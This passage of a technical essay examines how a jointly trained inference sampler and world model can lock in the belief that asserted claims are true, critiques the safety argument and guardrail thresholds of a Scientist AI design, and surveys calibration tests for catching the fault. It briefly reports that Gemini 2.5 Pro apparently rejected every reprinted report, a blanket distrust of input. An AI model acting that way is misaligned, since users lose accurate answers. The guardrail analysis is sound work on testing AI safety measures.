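Most of the explanations the sampler drops involve copying, because three independent sources are rarely all wrong. Its samples therefore include copying in 61% of unanimous cases instead of 66%. The M-step then lowers the estimated rate of copying and raises the estimated reliability of the sources, and both changes make "true, independent" more probable in the next round. By the fourth round, the model's own posterior probability of a false claim is below 5%, so a guardrail with that threshold would allow the procedure even with an exact sampler.

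A good fit to the data would hide the problem. Independent sources with a reliability of 0.91 agree on 76.2% of claims, close to the actual 76%. With only three sources, the data can't distinguish agreement due to copying from agreement because the sources are nearly always right. Replacing the faulty sampler with an exact one therefore wouldn't make the model recover copying, since exact EM can settle on any combination of copying and reliability that predicts the right number of claims on which the sources split.

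More sources per claim would provide the missing evidence. With ten sources, the correct model predicts a nine-to-one split for 13% of claims. A model that leaves out copying but predicts the same share of unanimous claims would predict such a split for 34%.

### The Explainer and the Predictor

The 2026 Scientist AI design has no fixed world model to stop such a loop. The Explainer proposes hidden statements that might explain a record, but the Predictor supplies their truth values. Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth".

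Training on the record "source A said X" works roughly as follows. The Explainer proposes "X is true", as the design requires, and may also propose "A copied B". The Predictor gives each of these hidden statements a probability, samples truth values from those probabilities, and estimates how probable the record is given those values. Training then adjusts the Predictor so that the hidden statements better account for the record. To answer a question, the trained system can sample several sets of hidden statements and average the Predictor's answers over them.

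The Predictor thus supplies both sides of the comparison, estimating how likely X is to be true given that A said it and how likely A would be to say X if it were true. In the one-source case, it could assign X a prior probability of 0.5 and assume that A asserts X with probability 1 if X is true and 0 if X is false. By Bayes' rule, X is then certain once A has asserted it. These probabilities are consistent with each other and with the data, and they amount to the assertion-truth shortcut.

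Bengio and colleagues' main defence is a condition on the training objective, J. J must be zero when the Predictor equals the Bayesian posterior on every query, and positive otherwise (Requirement 3.34). Any sequence of Predictors that drives J to its minimum must also approach the posterior on every query. The self-confirming solution would then have a positive loss, so an optimizer that reached the minimum couldn't end up there.

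This is a stronger target than maximum likelihood. EM settles on one value of r, whereas the posterior averages over all the values that the data allow. In the one-source case, the data say nothing about r. If the prior treats every value between 0.5 and 1 as equally likely, the posterior does too, and an asserted claim is true with probability 75%. (A prior that favours short theories could give a much higher figure, and J can't correct a fault in its own target.)

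Consistency constraints are a second defence. The paper argues that an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion will break the rules of probability somewhere among its statements, and J penalizes this. The forced truth variables also prevent the system from avoiding the question of whether X is true. The statements also feed into the final prediction, so they have to improve it.

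These tests would catch a Predictor that labels a source unreliable and then treats its claims as certain. But the shortcut in the one-source case passes them all, because its numbers are consistent, its hidden statements include "X is true", and that statement predicts A's assertions perfectly. To penalize the shortcut, J would also have to compare the Predictor with the prior over causal models, including models in which sources make mistakes. In this design, the Explainer has to propose those models during training.

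The paper doesn't give a formula for J or report a trained Predictor. Its safety analysis treats J as a weighted average of losses on individual queries. Such an average has a unique minimum only if every query has some weight, and a real training run can sample only a tiny share of the queries. Bengio and colleagues set a minimum weight for queries about harm but none for queries about copying or error. They assume that training converges to the posterior on the queries users ask (Assumption 4.13), and leave to future work measuring how far training on a limited computing budget falls short of that.

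According to a footnote, Deleu and colleagues' 2022 work on sampling causal graphs with GFlowNets is an early implementation. In that work, a formula fixes each graph's score, so the sampler can't influence its own target.

The paper does prevent one feedback loop, because training uses a fixed dataset and the Predictor's released answers never return to the same run as a reward. Bengio and colleagues also suggest splitting J into a part for explaining the past and a part for predicting the future. Errors in the second part wouldn't change the beliefs learned in the first, so the Predictor couldn't adopt a belief because of its effect on the future. But the one-source loop occurs entirely within the first part, where the Predictor explains existing records.

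This also bears on Bengio and colleagues' argument that dangerous Predictors are rare because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If each error independently had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. The theorem does require that training not make dangerous Predictors much more common than they were among randomly initialized networks. They argue that training meets this condition because no training signal rewards harm.

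A feedback loop can push errors in the same direction even without such a reward. For example, overestimating one source's reliability makes every claim from that source look safer than it is. The paper accepts that a systematic error of meaning could be dangerous if it happened to line up with a harm, but relies on such errors being rare and on training not favouring them. The one-source case is a reason to test that assumption, because in this case training preserves the error once it appears.

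### Learning a grammar and its parser together

Joint training can still work well. The best-documented early example, from work on grammar, is *GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models* (Hu, Malkin and colleagues, 2023), which trains a generating model and a GFlowNet sampler together. The GFlowNet performs the E-step of expectation-maximization, and the M-step updates the generating model on the GFlowNet's samples.

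The first experiment used a toy problem in which each data point belongs to one of four clusters and to one of four smaller groups within that cluster. The model had to find the clusters' centres. The average log-likelihood per point was −5.79 with exact EM and −5.77 with the GFlowNet. With a sampler that chose the cluster and the smaller group separately, it was only −7.26, and the model put the centres in the wrong places. Such a sampler gives wrong answers even with a fixed model, as the sampler with separate answers for truth and copying did, and here its errors also made the model worse.

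The main experiment used sentences of up to 20 words. The generating model was a grammar, and the hidden fact was the tree grouping each sentence's words into phrases. For a simple type of grammar, an exact algorithm can sample these trees, so Hu and colleagues could compare joint training with EM using the exact posterior. The table gives the loss per word on new sentences, where lower is better.

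| How training inferred the trees | Loss per word |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior samples | 5.74 |
| GFlowNet, all techniques | 5.70 |
| GFlowNet without the sleep phase | 5.91 |
| GFlowNet without a short Markov chain Monte Carlo correction | 6.02 |
| Sleep phase only | 6.08 |

The full method did as well as exact sampling, so a learned sampler need not harm the model, but this result depended on several safeguards. When the grammar was fixed, the sleep phase alone (loss at most 6.03) was nearly as good as the full method (at most 5.97). It fell well behind when the grammar was being learned too. Hu and colleagues suggest that a changing target is hard to follow without exploration.

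They also updated the grammar only when a running average of the sampler's loss was below a threshold. Without this rule, the grammar tended to collapse, and most of its symbols almost disappeared from the inferred trees. The exact threshold made little difference. The four schedules they tried gave final losses between 5.76 and 5.79.

This rule would work for a truth sampler only if the loss revealed missing explanations. The collapsed sampler has zero trajectory balance loss on its own draws, so a threshold based on those draws would let it train the world model immediately. Hu and colleagues measured the loss on exploratory draws, which gives a missing explanation some chance of raising the loss.

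In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model of handwritten digits in which each image has a short hidden code. When the M-step always used the sampler's most probable code instead of a random draw, training took half as long. The loss on new images rose from 74.2 to 76.2 with the smallest set of code values, and by between 1.3 and 2.0 with the larger sets. This is the same kind of bias as the majority sampler's, and it again looks small enough for an engineer to accept for faster training.

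The grammar results also show how loosely the likelihood controls what a hidden variable means. In one version, Hu and colleagues gave the sampler an extra preference for trees shaped like those that linguists draw, then let it fade during training. The learned trees' agreement with human ones rose from 34.9 to 48.4 on a 100-point scale, while the loss per word got slightly worse, from 5.70 to 5.79. A temporary preference early in training therefore changed which structure the grammar learned. Similarly, the sampler's behavior early in joint training could have a lasting effect on what "X is true" means.

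### Language models trained on their own inferred thoughts

More recently, *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) applied EM to language models. It treats the text of a web page as the visible result of unwritten thinking. The hidden fact is a "latent thought", a passage of background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind the next few sentences. One network learns to be both the sampler, which writes the thought after reading the sentences, and the world model, which writes the thought first and then the sentences.

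Their best-known result doesn't involve a feedback loop. A model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 25.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems after training on thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, and 5.7% after training on the raw text alone. To see whether a model could improve on thoughts of its own, Ruan and colleagues built an EM loop called BoLT:

1. The current model draws four thoughts for each passage.
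2. It gives each thought an importance weight, as in reweighted wake-sleep, and keeps one at random in proportion to the weights.
3. The next model trains on the passages together with the chosen thoughts.

Ruan and colleagues included the second step because they were unsure whether a model could improve by training on its own unfiltered thoughts. In their main test, every round used the same 1.9 billion tokens of mathematical text and restarted from the same base model, so only the quality of the thoughts could differ between rounds. Scores on the mathematics problems rose through the third round, and a bound on the likelihood of new text improved through the fourth. The models also outperformed ones trained on the raw text with the same amount of computation. Drawing eight thoughts worked better than drawing four, and four worked better than two or one.

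They also tried freezing the thought-writer after an early round while the main model kept learning from new text. This worked less well than continuing to update the thought-writer, and the gap grew with each round. So freezing one half of the system, the obvious way to prevent feedback, makes the system less capable.

This doesn't show that BoLT would escape the one-source trap. The importance weights move the chosen thoughts toward the current model's posterior, but that model learned from the previous round's thoughts. If it has come to treat sources as perfectly reliable, a thought in which an asserted claim is false has a joint score of zero and will never be chosen, however many thoughts are drawn. The experiments used mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the following lines harder to predict, but a wrong belief about a rumour may not have that effect. The loop also started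 with help from GPT-4o-mini, which wrote thoughts for a separate 240 million tokens used to train the first model.

Ruan and colleagues warn that training a model on its own output may amplify particular biases, and they saw one possible case. When the model worked from a few examples, its scores on simpler word problems fell over the rounds, though it still beat the models trained on raw text. The decline disappeared after training on similar problems. The researchers think that training on so much mathematics may have weakened the model's general command of language. If so, the decline came from the choice of corpus rather than from training the model on its own output.

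Two papers from 2026 extend the idea. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* describes inserting generated thoughts before and after passages of training text. The later thought is meant to teach the model to assess what it has just written. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* proposes training on several sampled thoughts at once, so that at least one is likely to be good and irrelevant or incorrect ones contribute little to the loss.

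In mathematics, whether a thought makes the text that follows more probable is often a fair test of whether the thought is correct. The test is less reliable for testimony. After three outlets have reported a popular myth, the thought "this is true" and the thought "they all copied one mistaken source" can predict the fourth report equally well. The weight on each thought then depends on the prior probability the model assigned to it, which in joint training was learned from the model's own earlier guesses.

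## Testing whether the sampler or the world model is at fault

Suppose the system gives a 9.0% chance that a claim asserted by three sources is false. To find out whether the sampler or the world model needs repair, an engineer also needs the world model's exact posterior and the share of such claims that turn out to be false. If the 9.0% differs from the exact posterior, the sampler is at fault. If the exact posterior differs from the actual share, either the world model is at fault or it had too little evidence. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that misspecification, thin data or a bad prior can make the posterior itself wrong, while computing power limits how closely the Predictor can match it.

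Suppose the engineer checks 200 claims that all three sources asserted and finds 27 false, about as many as expected from the running example. The table shows the rule applied to three possible systems.

| Sampler: claim is false | Exact posterior of its world model | False claims found | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 13.7% | 27 of 200 | Neither; the evidence is thin |
| 9.0% | 13.7% | 27 of 200 | Sampler |
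| 1.5% | 1.5% | 27 of 200 | World model, which has no copying |

The first system gave each of the 27 false claims an 86.3% chance of being true. This was the right estimate because three assertions aren't enough evidence for a more certain one. Checking with the newsrooms might provide that evidence.

The engineer has to measure both gaps, because errors can cancel. Suppose a world model in which sources always copy puts the chance of falsehood at 20%, and its sampler understates that as 13.7%. The answers then match the facts although both components are wrong, and the errors may not cancel on the next text. Checked facts are also a weak test of the sampler. If the chance of falsehood is 9.0%, the expected number of false claims in 200 is 18, but chance typically moves the count by four or five, so 200 checks barely separate 9.0% from 13.7%. Comparing the sampler with the exact posterior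 requires no checked claims.

The rule shows which component is faulty, but not what caused the fault. If a collapsed sampler has made the world model unlearn copying during joint training, these tests will locate the fault in the world model. Repairing only the world model would then allow the same damage to recur.

### Exact answers on small cases

The first test uses texts with few enough hidden facts that a computer can quickly score every possible explanation. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million explanations. The comparison should cover every row, because a sampler that answers separately for truth and copying can get the 13.7% right and still give "false, independent" nine times its correct probability. If the sampler returns only draws, 100 draws give a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 9.0% from 13.7%. With 1,000 draws, the standard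 error is about 1.1 points.

How large a gap matters depends on how the sampler is used. Bengio and colleagues define a failure of "epistemic caution" as confidence that the posterior doesn't support. At one setting, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement more than 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%. The collapsed sampler fails because it gives the claim 100% and the posterior gives it 86.3%. The 9.0% sampler passes because it gives the claim 91%, which is below 95%. A guardrail with a threshold of 10% would need a stricter standard.

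For larger cases, a long run of Markov chain Monte Carlo can replace enumeration. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) compares the two sets of draws by training a neural network to tell them apart. If both sets come from the same distribution, the network can do no better than 50% accuracy. But accuracy close to 50% can hide a serious omission. Even the best possible classifier would identify only 56.8% of draws correctly for the collapsed sampler, which never outputs "false", and 55.3% for the 9.0% sampler. It is safer to also check which explanations are missing.

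The reference can be wrong too. *Posterior SBC* points out that the usual convergence checks can miss a bias even in very long chains, and that their warnings don't show the direction or size of the error. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) starts its chains from the amortized sampler's draws to save time. This is risky for a truth sampler, because if every chain starts at "true" and seldom crosses to "false", the reference will miss the same explanations the sampler missed, and the two will agree. Some chains should therefore start from explanations in which the claim is false.

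### Calibration on simulated text

Small cases can't show how the sampler handles longer texts. For those, Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced a test that needs no exact posterior. When the world model draws hidden facts and writes a text from them, those facts are themselves one draw from the posterior for that text. An exact sampler's draws should be indistinguishable from them. The test works as follows:

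1. Simulate hidden facts and a text.
2. Give the text to the sampler and collect, say, nine draws.
3. Turn each explanation into a number, such as 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true.
4. Count how many of the nine draws have a lower number than the simulated facts. This count is the rank, from 0 to 9.
5. Repeat for many texts and plot how often each rank occurs.

With yes-or-no facts, many of the numbers tie. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) resolves ties by choosing a rank at random among the tied positions. If the sampler is exact, each of the ten ranks should then occur equally often.

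Suppose the collapsed sampler also calls every claim false when all three sources are silent, and is exact when they split. When all three assert a false claim, all nine draws have a lower number than the simulated facts, so the rank is 9. When none of them asserts a true claim, all nine draws have a higher number, so the rank is 0. Over 1,000 simulated claims, ranks 0 and 9 each occur about 142 times and every other rank about 90 times, which gives a U-shaped histogram. Talts and colleagues interpret this shape as a sign that the posteriors are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased in one direction.

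Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations per bar, or 200 here. The two end bars would then each hold about 28 simulations instead of 20, which is suspicious but not decisive. Detecting smaller errors takes many more cases. On texts with three assertions, the 9.0% sampler produces the top rank 13% of the time instead of 10%, and that excess reaches two standard errors only after about 400 such texts.

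A sampler trained on the independent model passes this test perfectly while returning 1.5%, because the texts simulated from that model contain no copying and 1.5% of the unanimous claims in them are false. Talts and colleagues therefore limit the method to checking the computation in an analysis, and Modrák and colleagues add that it cannot detect a mismatch between the model and the process that produced the real data.

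### What calibration tests miss

A sampler can also be faulty even when the histogram is uniform. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, ran the test with 999 simulated datasets and found uniform ranks for each quantity separately. It warns that the test could still have missed an error in the quantities' joint distribution. The sampler with separate answers for truth and copying, trained with forward KL, has this fault. It passes the test on each answer separately, and only a test that involves both would detect the error.

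Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking explanations by their likelihood, p(x | z), because it depends on all the hidden facts and on the text. In their experiment with two correlated quantities, a sampler that ignored the correlation passed tests of each quantity alone, and the likelihood was the first quantity to reveal a serious problem. A sampler that ignores the text and returns the prior passes every test based on the hidden facts alone, but the likelihood exposed this fault within a handful of simulations. When the sampler ignored one of three data points, detection took about 20 simulations. When it ignored one of twenty, the overall likelihood showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations, although the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the fault fairly quickly. A test of whether the sampler uses bylines should therefore use the likelihood of the bylines.

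Coverage tests similarly check whether the sampler's 90% regions contain the simulated facts 90% of the time. *Robust parameter inference for Taiji via time-frequency contrastive learning and normalizing flows* (2026), written for a planned gravitational-wave observatory in space, found a range of distorted posteriors that passed such a test. It therefore adds a score that compares the full predicted distribution with the true value. For yes-or-no facts, log loss can serve as this score. On claims with three assertions, the 9.0% sampler has a log loss of 0.59 bits per claim, and the exact posterior has 0.58. Log loss ranks the two correctly, but an engineer who saw only the 0.59 couldn't tell that a lower loss was possible.

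The practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) warns that errors on different texts can average out, and that tests of individual texts take more computation and can introduce errors. *Posterior SBC* is one such test. It draws an explanation for a real text, simulates a further text from that explanation, and gives the sampler both texts. The first explanation's rank among the new draws should again be uniform. In a model with 50 groups of five measurements, this test detected a problem that ordinary calibration missed even with many simulations, because the problem was confined to a small region.

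The local version can miss a bias that matters here, although its designers think a biased sampler is very unlikely to stay consistent as more data arrive. Suppose the sampler drops every explanation in which the claim is false, both when given the first text and when given both texts, but keeps the others in the right proportions. Its draws are then exactly those of a Bayesian who started out certain that the claim was true. Such a reasoner stays consistent as data arrive, so the ranks are uniform.

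Newer tests look for where the sampler does worst. Chen, Bansal and Scott (2025), in *CoLT*, train a network to find, for each input, the neighbourhood whose probability under the sampler differs most from its probability under the posterior. In a toy problem, they blurred correct draws with noise of standard deviation 0.015. Their test detected the fault in 87.7% of trials, while a classifier of similar size detected it in none. With a standard deviation of 0.04, the rates were 100% and 6.5%. Simulation-based calibration and a standard coverage test did somewhat better than the classifier but much worse than their test.

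The advantage was smaller on ordinary bell curves, where the classifier also did reasonably well at detecting an extra peak. Chen and colleagues warn that a poorly trained search network may miss real faults, and that their benchmarks contain only artificial errors. Their proofs are for continuous quantities, so a truth sampler would need a version for yes-or-no facts.

If the engineer has real cases with known answers, the same histograms can test the sampler and the world model together. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) did this with 1,000 held-out cases. On its simplest task, samplers trained only on simulations failed the test, while the methods that also learned from enough real cases produced histograms close to uniform. On data from a wind tunnel, no method passed. A failure on real cases doesn't reveal which component caused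 it, so the engineer still needs the exact posterior for some of those cases.

### Importance weights and explanations from outside

Nobody can simulate the hidden facts behind a real text, but the world model can still score explanations of it. The importance weight of a draw is its joint score divided by the sampler's probability for it. If the sampler is exact, all the weights are equal. Engineers often summarize how unequal the weights are with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the number of draws when all the weights are equal.

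| Sampler | Importance weights | Effective sample size, 1,000 draws | Posterior share never drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | all 0.38 | 1,000 | 0% |
| The 9.0% sampler | 0.07 to 0.83 | about 890 | 0% |
| Collapsed sampler | all 0.33 | 1,000 | 13.7% |

The collapsed sampler gets a perfect score and beats the 9.0% sampler, even though only the 9.0% sampler draws every explanation. More draws don't change this. If the collapsed sampler still gave "false, copied" a probability of 0.01%, nine in ten runs of 1,000 draws would also look perfect. In most of the other runs, that explanation would appear once, with a weight of 500, and the effective sample size would fall below 3. Repeating the run with fresh draws is worthwhile, because a swing in effective sample size from 1,000 to 3 is itself a warning sign.

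Li and colleagues use a more refined check. They fit a curve to the largest weights to estimate how heavy the tail is, a number called Pareto k-hat. With more than 2,000 draws, they accept the weighted results if k-hat is at most 0.7 and otherwise switch to Markov chain Monte Carlo. The collapsed sampler would pass this check because its weights are equal and so have no tail. Li and colleagues train their samplers with forward KL, which tends to spread probability too widely when training is insufficient. Weighting can usually correct this if there aren't too many hidden facts. They note that samplers trained with reverse KL are less suited to the method.

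Finding an omission requires proposing an explanation that the sampler didn't. Suppose a program adds "they copied one origin, and it was wrong" whenever several sources agree. The world model gives this explanation a joint score of 0.050. The collapsed sampler's weights imply that all the joint scores add up to 0.328. Adding the new explanation raises the total to at least 0.378, so the sampler gives zero probability to an explanation that makes up about 13% of the total joint score found so far.

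One such seed can prove that the sampler has lost something, but the engineer can't rule out a loss, however many seeds they try. Good sources of seeds are people who know the subject, a second sampler with different training, and simple templates for error, copying and deceit. When the sampler writes in English, the engineer also has to look for paraphrases, because the sampler may give little probability to one wording and plenty to another.

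Refitting only the sampler on the test cases, as Zhang and colleagues did, can also measure the sampler's share of the fault, which is the resulting rise in the evidence lower bound. This works only if the refitted sampler comes close to the best possible one. If refitting starts from the collapsed sampler and uses only its own draws, the bound doesn't move, and the measured gap is zero when the real gap is 0.147 nats. Refitting should start from several places, or with the seeds included.

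### Whether real texts look unlike simulated ones

A sampler can pass every simulated test and still fail on real texts unlike those it was trained on. Li and colleagues screen for such texts by summarizing each one as a few numbers and measuring how far they lie from the average simulated text, relative to the spread of the simulated texts. They flag any text farther out than 95% of the simulated ones. By design, the test also flags one in twenty texts that fit the model perfectly, but the only consequence is a slower check.

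Li and colleagues caution that a small distance doesn't guarantee a good posterior, and the forty outlets from the sleep phase are an extreme example. The world model mostly produces texts with 0, 40, about 32 or about 8 assertions, which average 20. If the summary is the number of assertions, a 20-20 split therefore has a distance of zero, even though the model almost never produces one. A test based on how common each count is would flag it.

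Other detectors compare whole distributions, for example with the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much the averages of many features differ between two sets of data. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* uses simulated data to set a threshold for this discrepancy at a chosen rate of false alarms, and applies its correction only when the discrepancy exceeds the threshold. Mild contamination stayed below the threshold, so the correction was never applied. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* combines this kind of detector with posterior predictive checks, in which the fitted model generates new data to compare with the real data.

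When a text is flagged, the world model, the sampler, or both could be at fault, because the model rarely produces such texts and the sampler has been trained on few of them. The next step is a long Monte Carlo run on that text. If the sampler's results differ from the run's, the sampler needs work, whether or not the model is also at fault.

Even a clear failure of the world model doesn't show what to change. The model that treats sources as independent predicts that they split on 48 of 100 claims, give or take about 5. If they split on only 24, the model is wrong. Adding copying to the model would correct the prediction, but so would raising the sources' reliability to 0.91, as joint training did. Raising reliability also removes nearly all doubt about unanimous claims. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) presents a general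 method for detecting that a model is wrong, but leaves open how to find which part has failed.

An engineer can compare candidate repairs by how probable each makes the real texts. Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* that computing this probability through each model's posterior works better than training a network to pick the model directly. Adding self-consistency training on real data helped further when the likelihood was available, even when the models were badly wrong.

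But a faulty sampler can bias this comparison. The three assertions have a probability of 0.38 under the model with copying and 0.26 under the model without it, a ratio of 1.46. If both models' samplers drop the false explanations, the estimates become 0.328 and 0.256, and the ratio falls to 1.28. The estimate falls more for the model with more minority hypotheses, so the sampler should pass its own tests before anyone uses it to choose between models.

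### Matched questions about truth and assertion

Some faults in the world model can't be detected from the text alone. For example, when all sources copy one origin, a model in which every assertion is true predicts the same texts as the correct model. Finding such faults requires questions whose answers somebody knows independently of the text.

Bengio and colleagues propose, but don't run, stress tests for this. They suggest asking about the same claim in both forms, "X is true" and "source S said X", and checking that answers stay the same when a claim is paraphrased or translated and are consistent across claims that contradict or entail each other. They also suggest testing subjects on which the training data consist mostly of what people said, and inspecting the hidden statements that the Explainer proposes.

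The popular myth with a prior probability of 0.1 is a useful test case because its two correct answers are far apart. The table shows both answers after three sources have asserted the myth, along with the answers of two faulty systems. One faulty system reports how likely people are to assert the myth, and the other keeps only explanations in which the myth is true.

| Question | Exact posterior | Predicts assertions | Never says "false" |
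|---|---|---|---|
| Is the myth true? | 41.2% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Is it true, in other words? | 41.2% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Is it false? | 58.8% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Will a fourth source assert it? | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.2% |

Both faulty systems pass the paraphrase and contradiction tests, since their answers to paraphrased questions agree and their probabilities for contradictory statements add up to 100%. The first fails the matched pair because it gives the same answer to both questions. The second gives different answers, so it would pass a test that checked only for a difference. The score therefore has to depend on the size and direction of the difference, which must be checked against known facts.

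A list of popular misconceptions can't measure calibration, because its compiler picked each claim for being false. A system that correctly gives widely repeated claims of this kind a 13.7% chance of being false will look badly wrong on such a list. To measure calibration, the engineer should select widely repeated claims without regard to their truth and then have somebody check them. The misconceptions are still useful for matched questions and for comparing systems. The list also needs true claims that many people repeat and true claims that many people deny. Otherwise a system could score well by distrusting whatever is popular, as Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to do when it rejected every reprinted report.

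The answers must also stay out of the training data. If the dataset already contains a factual observation that the myth is false, the posterior treats that as certain, and the test measures only whether the system can look up the answer.

When the system fails a question, a long Monte Carlo run on the same world model can help locate the fault. If the run gives 41.2% and the system gives 95%, the sampler is at fault, perhaps because of an error left over from pretraining. If the run also gives 95%, more sampler training won't help. The engineer can then distinguish a faulty model from thin evidence by supplying the missing fact. In the original example, adding that the three newsrooms copied one report moves the correct model from 13.7% to 20%. The independent model has no variable for copying, so it either stays at 1.5% or can't represent the new information.

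### From symptom to repair

| Symptom | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler differs from an enumerated posterior | Sampler | Check that it can represent the posterior, then train it on draws from outside as well as its own |
| Ranks pile up at both ends on simulated text | Sampler is too certain | Simulate more cases and find which kinds of text cause the excess |
| Each fact passes alone, but likelihood ranks fail | Sampler treats linked facts as separate | Let each choice depend on earlier ones |
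| Equal weights, but a seeded explanation has a high joint score | Sampler has dropped an explanation | Train on the seed with trajectory balance, then try other seeds |
| Real text looks unusual, and the sampler disagrees with a long search | Sampler, and possibly the world model | Train the sampler on similar real texts, then retest the model |
| Real text looks unusual, and the sampler agrees with a long search | World model, if many texts do this | Compare models with different added causes, such as copying or higher reliability |
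| Exact posterior is wrong more often than it predicts on checked claims | World model | Look for a missing cause or a claim recorded as a fact |
| Exact posterior is uncertain, and wrong about as often as it predicts | Too little evidence | Find independent sources or measurements |
| "X is true" follows "people say X", even in the exact posterior | World model's meaning of "true" | Add independent checks where popular belief and fact differ |
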